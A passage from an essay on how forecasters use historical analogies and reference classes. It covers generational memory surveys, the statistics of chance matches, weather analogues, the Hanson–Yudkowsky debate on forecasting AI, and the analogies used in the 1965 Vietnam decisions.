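That difference could matter after a shock, when even well-informed people know little about what has just happened. But the experiments mostly measured knowledge by asking people how informed they felt, and the one that added a factual quiz did not find the pattern. The experimenters also supplied the lessons, and someone who recalls a precedent unprompted and has believed its lesson for years may rely on it more than someone who has just read about it.

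### Personal experience and generations

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that political leaders tend to draw analogies from events they experienced first-hand, events from their generation's formative years, and the last war. He had already proposed in 1968 that recent events shape perceptions more than remote ones, according to Elisabetta's (2010) summary of his article.

Eden had his own memories of the Rhineland crisis, so he fits the first item on the list. The last war is a less reliable guide to which analogy a leader will choose. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, names five leaders who invoked the lessons of Munich, from Harry Truman over Korea to George H. W. Bush over the Persian Gulf, more than fifty years after Munich. By then the United States had fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam. Bush had been a young navy pilot in the Second World War, so his choice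 fits the idea that leaders draw on their formative years better than the idea that they draw on the last war.

The sociologist Karl Mannheim proposed in the 1920s that events in youth influence people most. Schuman and Scott (1989) tested this idea in *Generations and Collective Memories* by asking a national sample of Americans to name especially important events or changes from the past 50 years. Different generations named different events, most often ones from their own adolescence and early adulthood.

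The Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991 offered a test of whether these memories affect the choice of analogy. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, Americans argued over whether the situation resembled the Second World War, with Saddam Hussein as Hitler, or Vietnam. Schuman and Rieger (1993), in *Historical Analogies, Generational Effects, and Attitudes Toward War in the United States*, collected survey data on the question from October 1990 to February 1991, before and during the war. Mannheim's theory implies that people who were young in the 1940s would lean towards the Second World War analogy and people who were young in the 1960s towards the Vietnam analogy. Schuman and Rieger report in *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war* that generation significantly affected which analogy people chose, and that the choice was strongly related to support for the war. But generation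 was only weakly related to support for the war.

One reason may be that generation is only one of several influences on the choice of analogy. Another is that people who already favoured a war may have picked the analogy that justified it, in which case the strong link between analogy and opinion is weak evidence for an effect of memory.

A later survey shows how large that second influence could be. In December 2004, Schuman and Corning asked 4,068 adults in five states whether the Iraq War was more like the Second World War or more like Vietnam (*Comparing Iraq to Vietnam*, 2006). About 60% chose Vietnam, 31% chose the Second World War and 10% were unsure. The table gives the share choosing Vietnam among those who picked one of the two.

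| Party | Born before 1939 | Born 1939 to 1956 | Born after 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 44% | 48% | 35% |
| Independent or other | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| Democrat | 89% | 89% | 79% |

In every party, people who had lived through the Vietnam War were more likely to choose it than people born too late to remember it. The gap between generations was at most 13 percentage points, whereas Democrats and Republicans of the same generation differed by more than 40. Only about 11% of the people sampled responded, but a second survey of 1,019 people in Ohio seven months later found the same pattern.

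People who were aged 12 to 29 in 1968, the peak of public attention to Vietnam, chose it as an analogy no more often than people who were older at the time. The oldest respondents, born in 1926 or earlier, fit the idea of formative years even less well. Many had been in their teens or twenties during the Second World War, yet 74% of the group chose Vietnam.

Schuman and Corning explain this by the difference between recall and recognition. Their question named both wars, so respondents only had to judge which one fitted better, and anyone who remembered Vietnam could do that. Schuman and Scott's question asked people to name an event from memory, so their formative years did matter. Similarly, a review of surveys from 1985 to 2010, *Generational Memory and the Critical Period*, found that events in youth have a disproportionate effect on what people recall, but that the evidence that they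 affect attitudes to the Gulf War and the Iraq invasion is mixed.

On the first day of a shock, forecasters have to recall an analogy themselves, so the events of their youth probably influence them most then. Once newspapers and officials have suggested analogies, everyone else only has to choose among them. *American Newsmagazine Coverage of the Persian Gulf War* (Wells and King, 1994) found that three newsmagazines compared the Gulf War to the Second World War more often than to Vietnam. Readers of all ages saw the same comparisons, which would tend to reduce the differences between generations in the analogies they use.

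### Memory and beliefs about economic and health risks

Economists have found similar effects in beliefs about risk. In 2020, when almost nobody had experience of a pandemic, Pedro Bordalo and co-authors surveyed Americans about how deadly Covid was. Older people underestimated their own risk of dying and young people overestimated theirs. People who had suffered more health problems were more pessimistic, even about the risk to others. Their poor health could be a good reason to worry about themselves, but it was not evidence about other people's risk.

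The economists explain the pattern with a model in which people imagine a new risk using whatever experiences they recall, including unrelated ones. A past hardship raises the perceived risk if it makes a bad outcome easier to imagine, but it can also lower it by crowding out more relevant memories. If the model is right, a personal memory can affect a forecast even if the forecaster never names a precedent.

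William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Robert Shiller analyzed 26 years of surveys in which American investors estimated the chance of a one-day stock market crash like those of 1929 or 1987 in the next six months. The estimates were far above the historical frequency. They rose after market falls, after the financial press drew attention to bad market news, and after rare disasters unrelated to the markets. Investors might learn something about the chance of a crash from recent falls, but almost nothing from an earthquake.

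In later work the three economists measured how closely newspaper articles resembled the stories the press told after 1929, 1987 and other crashes. These stories spread widely once they appeared and helped to predict how volatile prices would be. This could mean that journalists mention 1929 when they sense real trouble, or that investors who read about 1929 trade more nervously. If investors do react this way, the analogy partly brings about what it predicts, which makes it harder to judge as a forecast.

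### When relying on recent events is reasonable

Memory is often a good guide. Tversky and Kahneman call availability a valid clue to frequency, because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. There is also good reason to favour recent events, because the world changes and old cases come from conditions that no longer hold.

How much weight the latest event deserves depends on how fast things are changing. Suppose that a series of similar events reflects some underlying condition that drifts at random over time, and that luck also affects how each event turns out. The best estimate of the present condition then gives the latest event a weight of K, the one before it K(1 − K), the one before that K(1 − K)², and so on. The formula for K is

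K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

where q is the variance of the drift between one event and the next, divided by the variance due to luck. If the drift is typically as large as the effect of luck, q is 1 and the latest event deserves 62% of the weight. If the drift is typically a tenth as large, q is 0.01 and the latest event deserves only about 10%, while the ten most recent events together deserve about 63%. A changing world is therefore a good reason to discount old cases, but it justifies relying mainly on a single case only when conditions change very fast.

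When conditions change fast, even the latest event can be out of date. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its German border between the wars. French planners had correctly learned from the First World War, the most recent major war, that defenders had the advantage, since attacks on well-defended positions had gained little ground with enormous losses. That lesson failed when tanks and aircraft made it possible to bypass and cut off strongpoints.

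Recent experience is also a poor guide to events larger than any it includes. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by Robert Kates in which the most recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that people managing land on flood plains thought worth preparing for.

The argument from change does not justify favoring vivid or personally remembered events either, because being there or having just read a gripping account of an event does not make it more typical. President Kennedy was impressed by Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of the outbreak of the First World War published shortly before the Cuban missile crisis. The book may have made him more cautious, but according to E-International Relations it got an important point wrong by portraying Europe's leaders as ignorant of their own countries' military plans. Relying on it would then be a reasoning failure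 with a good result, by the distinction made earlier.

Eden's faulty account of 1936 suggests that living through an event does not give people a better understanding of its causes. He also based his case on the Rhineland, although Iran's oil nationalisation was fifteen years more recent.

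## How much a resemblance is worth as evidence

An event that comes to mind easily may still be a good precedent. To judge how far it supports a forecast, it helps to write the argument out in full:

1. The target shares certain features with the source.
2. The source had a certain outcome.
3. Those features bear on that outcome.

The conclusion is that the target will probably have the same outcome.

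### The relevance premise

A good history book is enough to check whether two events share certain features and how the earlier one ended. It is much harder to establish the relevance premise, which is that those features bear on the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates why this premise is needed with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Being the same colour, for swans, follows the same logical rules as being the same length, for line segments. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do too.

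Textbook versions of the argument from analogy usually leave out the premise that the shared properties are relevant to the conclusion. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* criticizes the common view that a good analogy only needs two things with many properties in common for the same omission. However many properties they share, concluding that they also share a particular further property requires another premise.

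People arguing about wars also leave out the relevance premise, the claim that the similarities matter to the outcome. In 2025, critics of President Trump's proposal that Ukraine give up territory for peace compared it with Munich. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) points out that this comparison commits them to the view that the factors common to both cases decide the outcome, and that the differences, such as Russia having nuclear weapons when Nazi Germany had none, don't matter. That view may be right, but it is much harder to defend than the claim that Ukraine's situation resembles Munich. Eden was unusual in 1956 because he gave Parliament a mechanism that served as a relevance premise, so his critics had a specific claim to dispute.

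How strong would the premise have to be to make the conclusion certain? Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), answered this with what they called a determination rule:

Q = F(P₁, P₂, …, Pₘ)

Here Q is the outcome, P₁ to Pₘ are the features, and F is some function, which nobody needs to know in detail. The rule means that any two cases with the same features must have the same outcome. Suppose a used car's year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine what a particular buyer will pay for it. If the buyer would pay $8,000 for one car, they would pay $8,000 for any other car that matches it in all six respects. The first car's price adds information because the rule alone doesn't give a price.

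After a shock, forecasters have no rule that links the features two cases share to the outcome. Medical researchers don't have one either when they test drugs on animals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and they run the tests partly to catch reactions that no theory predicted. In practice, calling the shared features relevant means claiming that cases with them are more likely to have the outcome than cases without them. A single past case can't establish this, because it shows only that the features and the outcome occurred together once.

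### How often chance produces a match

Counting similarities does not reliably show how likely two things are to share another property. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree on nine of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they share any other. But two fair coins that match on nine of ten flips still have only a 0.5 probability of matching on the next.

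Suppose a forecaster describes the target by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the leader is a dictator and whether he broke a treaty. Suppose also that the past cases are unrelated to the target, and that each feature is equally likely to be present or absent in a past case, independently of the others. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of matches and mismatches. One matches on all ten features, 10 match on nine and 45 match on eight, so the chance that a given case matches on eight or more is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. The chance that none of 30 past cases does so is (1 − 56/1,024)³⁰, or about 19%, so at least one will match on eight or more features about 81% of the time.

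| Features that match | Chance for one unrelated case | Chance for at least one of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 17% | 99.7% |
| 8 or more | 5.5% | 81% |
| 9 or more | 1.1% | 28% |
| All 10 | 0.1% | 3% |

If the outcome is also a coin flip, the best match will have the same outcome as the target half the time. Under Mill's rule, the estimated chance would be 80% or more.

Real forecasters have even more freedom, because they choose the features as well as the case. Suppose they list only ten of 20 possible features. They can then present a case that matches the target on just eight of the 20 as matching on eight out of ten. An unrelated case matches on at least eight of 20 about 87% of the time, so most unrelated events would do, without a search through 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to Mill's rule. Nobody can say how many properties a thing has, so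 the proportion of shared ones depends on how people count. The list is also never a random sample, because advocates of the analogy pick out similarities and critics pick out differences.

With enough explanations to choose from, people can fit one to any set of past events, but it then fails on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compares an overfitted theory to a suit cut so closely for one person in one pose that it fits nobody else, or even the same person after he breathes out. He also cites the statistician Persi Diaconis on B.D., a man who seemed to have psychic powers. B.D. did not say beforehand which result would count as a success, and some coincidence or other is far more likely than any particular one named in advance. Someone who looks for precedents only after a shock can likewise count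 whatever resemblance turns up as a match.

### Adding a match to a base rate

Even a real match should only adjust the base rate. The adjustment is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the match = odds before × (how often the match appears when the outcome follows ÷ how often it appears when the outcome doesn't)

Suppose 20% of a reference class had the outcome, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a resemblance is twice as common in cases that had the outcome as in cases that didn't, it doubles the odds to 2 to 4. That is a probability of 33%, so the outcome is still less likely than not. A resemblance would have to multiply the odds by four to bring the probability to 50%, and by 16 to bring it to 80%. With a base rate of 2%, doubling the odds gives only about 4%.

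A match found by searching is weaker evidence than that. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the target is the same kind of event as one of the 30 past cases, and that if it is, a search will certainly find a match on eight features. If it isn't, the search will still find such a match 81% of the time. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds by only 1/0.81, or about 1.23, and raises the probability from 20% to about 24%.

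One unusual shared feature can be stronger evidence than several common ones. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine as treatments for spasms. One, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He thought it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this. The curved tail was strong evidence because other drugs did not cause it. Forecasters learn less from finding an angry leader, a broken promise and hesitant allies in both a past crisis and a current one, because these features appear in many crises, whatever happens next.

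### Past weather maps

Weather forecasters have far more past cases than historians do, and better records of them. They can look for a past day with a map like today's and predict that the weather will develop as it did then. *The prediction of future from the past* credits the meteorologist Edward Lorenz with formulating this method mathematically in 1969. Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere, about 3,650 in all, and found many mediocre matches but no good ones.

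A longer record would hardly have helped. Van Den Dool (1994), in *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?*, calculated that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two flow patterns over an area that large that matched within observational error. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. The wait is so long because the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of features that must match. In the coin-flip example, a perfect match takes about 1,000 cases on average for ten features, a million for 20, and 10³⁰ for 100.

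Forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, face the same problem, with far fewer past cases to draw on. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on a US government climate site, describes a forecast based on the six past cases most similar to the current one. Those six later developed very differently from one another. Any rule for choosing the cases leaves out something relevant, and because the ocean and atmosphere are fluids, even tiny differences can grow quickly.

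The method works better on narrower questions. In an earlier paper, van den Dool used it to forecast conditions at a single spot in 12-hour steps. He usually found several good matches, and his forecasts beat the assumption that nothing would change. They were more reliable when the matches agreed with one another.

After a shock, a forecaster could take the same approach and ask whether the canal will still be open in a month, instead of what will happen to the Middle East. Fewer things have to match for the narrower question, so more past cases are close enough to use. But political events have no equivalent of a weather map, and there is no agreement on what to measure.

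### Correlated features and causal knowledge

The coin-flip example leaves out the correlations between real features. An animal with feathers almost certainly has a beak. Mill thought analogy worked well for newly discovered species because naturalists already knew so much about plants and animals. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and the way metals conducted it. He correctly suggested that lightning would also be attracted to pointed metal, although he knew of no cause connecting that property with the other 12.

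A long list of shared features isn't always good evidence. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These features generally occur together on planets, whether or not anything lives there. Correlation among the features supports a forecast only if the outcome is correlated with them too.

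Correlation between features also makes impressive matches easier to find by chance. If the ten features in the coin-flip example came in five pairs that were always present or absent together, the chance that an unrelated case matched on eight or more would rise from 5.5% to 19%. Among 30 unrelated cases, at least one such match would be almost certain. Two leaders who are both dictators, censor the press, jail opponents and rig elections share something closer to one similarity than four, because these traits tend to occur together.

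Causal knowledge is a better guide because it helps people decide which features to count. The philosopher Mary Hesse accepted an analogy only if the shared features were causally related to the outcome in the source and the target lacked nothing essential to that cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal requirement as on the right track but slightly too strict, since it would exclude Franklin's argument. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* also uses causes to decide which similarities are relevant.

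If a forecaster uses causal knowledge to choose three of the ten features before searching, an unrelated case will match on all three one time in eight, so about four of 30 cases will match by chance. A match on those three is a better basis for a forecast than a more impressive-sounding match on eight, because the three affect the outcome. It also gives the forecaster several cases whose outcomes they can count.

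After a shock, forecasters have just learned that their understanding of causes was incomplete. Some of what they knew will still be true. When Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956, for example, it still needed ships to pay tolls.

### The reference class problem

Every event, like Suez, belongs to several classes, which may have different base rates. There is no general rule for choosing the right one, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Narrowing the class makes its cases more like the target but leaves fewer of them. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about the problem for years, because there is no agreement on what advanced AI should be compared with.

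In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, part of a mailing-list exchange in October 2005, Yudkowsky denied that past cases could show when AI would arrive. He thought the outside view had worked for Kahneman's curriculum team because the class of similar projects was obvious. Analogies are different, he wrote, because people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson had suggested collecting past predictions of events that the predictor called unlike anything before, and checking how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No list of the predictions Hanson wanted existed, so whoever compiled one would have to decide which to include.

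Hanson replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He added that simple statistical models often beat expert intuition. He quoted a paper in which Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue that people tend to treat important decisions as unique even when information about similar ones is available.

In 2008 Hanson offered a forecast of his own. His article in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* used "singularity" to mean a sudden change to a much faster rate of growth, such as the Industrial Revolution. A blog post from the same month listed four modes of growth:

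| Mode | Began | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | Population | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | Number of farmers | 860 years |
| Industry | about 1730 | The economy | 58 years at first, now about 15 |

Hanson extrapolated from these figures that the economy would double every one to two weeks in the next mode, which he thought machine intelligence might bring about. The doubling time fell by factors of about 150, 270 and 57 at the three transitions. The simplest calculation from his table, dividing today's 15-year doubling time by each factor, gives a wide range of about three to 14 weeks, all longer than he forecast. The four modes also involve growth in different things.

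Yudkowsky (2008), in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, attacked this kind of reasoning in general, including the expectation that a neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, would become intelligent because it resembled a brain. He objected that the artificial neurons resembled real ones "the way that a ball bearing resembles a foot", and that earthworms have neurons too. A computer chip adds correctly because its designers understood addition, not because its beads of solder look like an abacus. He accepted the outside view for Christmas shopping, where the same causes produce each case, but thought it failed when the cases differed more.

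A later commenter quoted the passage on neural networks and wrote that it had aged poorly. The strongest AI systems are now neural networks. Yudkowsky was right that resemblance to a brain did not show they would work, but wrong to claim that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how the algorithm would produce intelligence. Under his follow-up post *Failure By Analogy*, another commenter had defended analogy as a way to generate guesses. For example, someone who sees birds flapping their wings has good reason to try flapping wings on a flying machine, if they then test it. By that standard, the resemblance to a brain justified trying neural networks but not being confident that they would work.

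Hanson (2008), in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, answered that no feature is superficial in itself. A hammer and a mask may have a similar texture and colour, which is irrelevant to how hard they are to carry but matters a lot to how they would look on a wall. The chosen features have to suit the question, and he thought that studies of innovation and economic growth supplied suitable ones for AI. This is a fair answer to the charge of superficiality, but it moves the disagreement to the relevance premise, and Hanson's four growth modes can't show whether growth economics captures what matters about machines that improve themselves.

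In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky gave the name "reference class tennis" to the problem of people choosing different comparisons for the same event. One user of the forum LessWrong had grouped the arrival of superhuman AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true, implying no transformation. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry, implying very fast growth across the whole economy. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would group it with the origin of life and the emergence of human design, which suggest that the change will have hardly any precedent and that anyone predicting more of the same will look far too cautious.

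Yudkowsky contrasted this with forecasting when a student will finish an essay. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. He compared such forecasts to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones, because the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. That is a useful test, but a new case can pass it too easily when the old ones are very mixed. Hanson's growth modes differ so much from each other that almost any transformation would fit among them, but that variety also makes them a poor basis for a precise forecast.

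Hanson objected in the comments that he had given many other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to forecast contact with aliens. Hanson thought previous examples of contact were the obvious reference class. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't instead extrapolate a trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advanced, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. People who agree on the cases can still get opposite forecasts if one averages them and another follows a trend.

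*Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) recommends using several reference classes rather than looking for a single correct one, and writing "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Comparing the classes at least shows how much a forecast depends on which one is chosen. The choice hardly matters when the classes give similar base rates, but no average of them deserves much confidence when the rates range from zero to near certainty, as they do for AI.

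Another response is to be stricter about terms. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, noted that people used "outside view" to mean trend extrapolation, deference to experts and plain suspicion of strange ideas, as well as reference classes. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and argued that the good experimental record of reference classes was giving the other methods unjustified credibility. He described an analogy as "like a reference class but with lower standards", since it can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. He also rejected the argument that, because nobody has seen a rapid rise of human-level AI, forecasters must use the outside view for it. The outside view would work much better, he wrote, if people had seen many.

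A later reviewer replied that people also misuse words like "truth" but don't give them up, and that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer advised people instead to say what they mean by the phrase. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his original advice. Another reviewer kept using both terms, "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms.

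*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argued that AI has changed what one person can achieve so much that historical base rates for individual impact no longer apply. Hanson had predicted in 2008 that people would make this kind of excuse, and compared it to claims during the dotcom boom that the old rules no longer held. Either the argument or the warning could be right after a shock, since some shocks do change the conditions that produced the base rate. One way to tell is to check whether forecasts based on the old reference class have started to miss, and in which direction.

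## Analogies in foreign-policy crises, and whether they drive decisions

Officials may use an analogy to decide what to do or, as in some of the cases described earlier, to defend a choice they have already made. Political scientists have argued for decades over which is more common, often focusing on the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong made the best-known case that analogies shape decisions. He interviewed senior officials, read newly declassified documents, and concluded that analogies to the Korean War, the Munich Agreement and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu can account for what the United States did in Vietnam.

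### Six uses of an analogy

In Khong's framework, an analogy can help a policymaker do six things. The Korean War, applied to Vietnam, illustrates all of them:

1. Define the situation. North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, so an official with Korea in mind would see Vietnam as one country attacking another, not as a civil war.
2. Judge the stakes. Many officials believed that Moscow had been testing American resolve in Korea, which made Vietnam seem important far beyond its borders.
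3. Find a response. The United States sent troops to Korea.
4. Estimate the chances of success. Those troops kept South Korea out of communist hands.
5. Judge whether the response is right. Defending a victim of invasion seemed moral.
6. Notice the dangers. China entered the Korean War in late 1950, as American forces neared its border.

The estimates of success and danger are forecasts, so events can show whether they were right. The estimate of danger matters most to Khong's argument. Hostility to communism could explain why President Lyndon Johnson intervened in Vietnam, but it explains less well why he chose gradual bombing and a step-by-step build-up over a much heavier attack on the North. Khong argues that the analogy to the Korean War explains both, because it gave officials a reason to fight and a reason to avoid provoking China.

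Khong also used psychology research to explain why policymakers often use analogies badly. Once people have an analogy in mind, they tend to fit new information to it, so they can hold on to it despite a lot of contrary evidence.

### The three analogies of 1965

By the end of June 1965 the United States had nearly 70,000 troops in South Vietnam, supporting its government against the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to raise the total to about 175,000. France had fought the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement, in Vietnam for seven years and given up after losing its garrison at Dien Bien Phu in May 1954.

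| Analogy | Leading advocates | What they expected | What they favoured | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Johnson and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state | American troops could save the South, but China might enter the war if they went too far | Sending troops, with limits on attacks against the North | China sent no combat troops to the South, which fell in 1975 |
| Munich | Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador | Retreat would encourage more aggression and perhaps lead to a world war | Any option except withdrawal | Communists also took Laos and Cambodia in 1975, but no world war followed |
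| Dien Bien Phu | George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department | A long war with heavy casualties and no victory | A negotiated way out | The United States withdrew its troops in 1973 without having won |

Ball had been sceptical for years. In an interview published by Columbia University, he said his doubts came partly from working with the French during their war, which fits Jervis's point about first-hand experience. By his own account, he told President Kennedy in 1961 that 300,000 American soldiers would be in Vietnam's paddies and jungles within five years. At the end of 1966 there were about 385,000.

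Ball also attacked the Korea analogy directly. In October 1964 he sent senior colleagues a long memorandum that, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, set out four options: continuing as before, taking over the war, bombing the North and working for a political settlement. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, for a stable government, against an army that had crossed a border. South Vietnam had unstable governments, and its enemy was a rebellion that had local support and was joined by men who slipped in gradually from the North. These are better objections than most because they bear on whether troops would succeed.

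*From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (*American Diplomacy*, 2011) argues that the major communist powers directed the Korean War, so much that their aims eclipsed those of local communists, but that the conflict in Vietnam had indigenous roots. On this view, Ball was right about Vietnam, and his opponents remembered Korea correctly but were wrong to apply it to Vietnam.

On 30 June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, compared the American position in Vietnam with France's in 1954 in a memorandum reproduced in Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965). He wrote that France had been unstable, divided over the war and trying to restore colonial rule, while the United States was answering a request for help and Americans were "in general, politically united". He concluded that the two situations were not fundamentally alike.

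Bundy checked his precedent more carefully than most officials have, but he compared the end of France's war with the beginning of America's. By 1954 France had been fighting for seven years, whereas in 1965, as Bundy himself noted, neither side had yet fully committed its forces. It would have been more useful to ask whether Americans would still be united after several years of casualties. Even the polls he cited were mixed. In the latest Gallup poll at the time, 26% wanted to stop military action, 21% wanted to increase it, 20% wanted to continue the present course and 28% had no opinion.

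On 1 July, in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) forecast that the alternative to a compromise was almost certainly a protracted war, with mounting casualties and no assurance of a satisfactory result. He thought that once casualties were large, the United States would be unable to stop without humiliation, and that humiliation was more likely than success. In Teaching American History's *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, another paper from the same weeks, he proposed giving Saigon's leaders a month to form a government of national unity, and cutting aid if they failed. He expected this to produce either a break with Washington or a government willing to negotiate with the Viet Cong.

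The two sides met on 21 July. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, Ball asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid large battles, as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. Ball's account of the French war was incomplete, since the Viet Minh, according to Bundy's memorandum, had launched repeated large assaults from 1950 on. Johnson asked what would stop North Vietnam from matching any American increase. Wheeler put the chance that more men would come at 50-50 and said the North would be foolhardy to send a quarter of its army, since this would leave it exposed.

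Ball also used the Korean War. He showed Johnson a chart of how public support for it had fallen as casualties rose, and argued that a long war would create pressure to strike harder at the North. He conceded that if the Americans left, the South would end up under Hanoi's control. Lodge agreed, but said that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war, and compared staying out to "our indolence at Munich".

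A week later Johnson announced an immediate increase to 125,000 troops, with more to follow as needed, but he did not call up the 235,000 reservists McNamara had recommended mobilising.

### Which forecasts came true

Ball's main forecast was right. American troop numbers passed 540,000 in 1969, more than 58,000 Americans died, and by August 1968 more than half of the Americans Gallup polled said sending troops had been a mistake. The North sent more than 100,000 men south in 1968 alone, a move Wheeler had considered foolhardy.

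Ball's forecast about China was wrong. In January 1966, during a pause in the bombing, he drew on Korea to argue against resuming it. He wrote in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that sustained bombing would "more than likely lead us into war with Red China". Johnson resumed the bombing within days. China sent anti-aircraft and engineering troops to North Vietnam, but the war Ball feared did not happen. American commanders kept most of the bombing away from the Chinese border, so the fear of another Korea may have helped to prevent that war. Ball was right when he reasoned from France and wrong when he reasoned from Korea, which is a reason to doubt that his success came from a general gift for choosing analogies.

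Lodge's forecast is harder to score because Johnson never withdrew, and nobody can show what would have followed a withdrawal in 1965. The fall of Saigon in 1975 brought no world war, and Thailand, which Ball had named as the main problem after a withdrawal, did not become communist. But by then the United States was on much better terms with China, and supporters of the war can argue that ten years of fighting gave Thailand and its neighbours time to grow stronger.

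### What the documents prove

The records support Khong in two ways. Officials used the analogies in classified papers and closed meetings, where they had no public to persuade. Bundy also refuted the French analogy in detail, which suggests that at least some officials thought it might affect the decision.

But analogies take up only a few lines of the notes of 21 July, which are a summary and not a transcript. The participants spent far more time on troop numbers, the weakness of the Saigon government and American credibility. Johnson asked whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger if it broke the word of three presidents, a worry that didn't depend on any analogy. He may also have already decided, since Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, had cabled McNamara in Saigon on 17 July that Johnson intended to approve the troops. If so, the analogies in the meeting came too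 late to cause the decision, although earlier ones could have. Lodge and Ball were also both trying to persuade the president, even though the meeting was closed.

The limits on the war also have a rival explanation in domestic politics. In July 1965 Johnson was getting his domestic reforms, the Great Society, passed. Herring, in *The War Bells Have Rung*, argues that he went to war quietly to protect them. A reserve call-up would have started a loud debate in Congress about the cost of the war. Fear of another Chinese intervention and fear for the Great Society would both lead to a quiet, gradual build-up, so we can't tell from the build-up which mattered more.

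Johnson later wrote, in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, that he had been convinced a retreat would open the path to a third world war. That matches Lodge's argument, but Johnson was writing after the Vietnam War had damaged his reputation, and he had good reason to stress the stakes.

### After 11 September 2001

President George W. Bush rejected the Gulf War as a model at a National Security Council meeting the day after the September 11 attacks. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Mumford quotes, Bush was annoyed that his advisers all had that war in mind, because he considered it "the wrong analogy". In 1991 the United States had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then won a ground war in about 100 hours. Bush expected a slower campaign, and turned to the Vietnam War as an analogy instead.

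Bush's advisers took other lessons from Vietnam. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was reminded of it because the new war seemed to lack a coherent plan. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wanted relentless bombing because he associated pauses with Vietnam. Bush himself worried about losing public support as Johnson had. Historians disagree about the lessons too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* notes that some people take Vietnam as a warning about the limits of American power, while others cite the atrocities that followed the defeat as a reason to use power more assertively. Knowing that Bush's government had Vietnam in mind was therefore not enough to predict what it would do.

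Both analogies were partly right about Afghanistan. The Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaeda, lost Kabul about five weeks after the bombing began, much as someone thinking of the Gulf War might have expected. But the war lasted almost twenty years, and the Taliban retook the city in August 2021. Bush correctly expected a long war, but he had not forecast defeat, so he doesn't deserve credit for that part of the resemblance.

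The episode supports Khong on timing, since Bush raised the comparison before he had a detailed plan. He also cared partly about what the public would expect, which supports the rival view and shows that the two uses can overlap in a single remark.

### The case that analogies come afterwards

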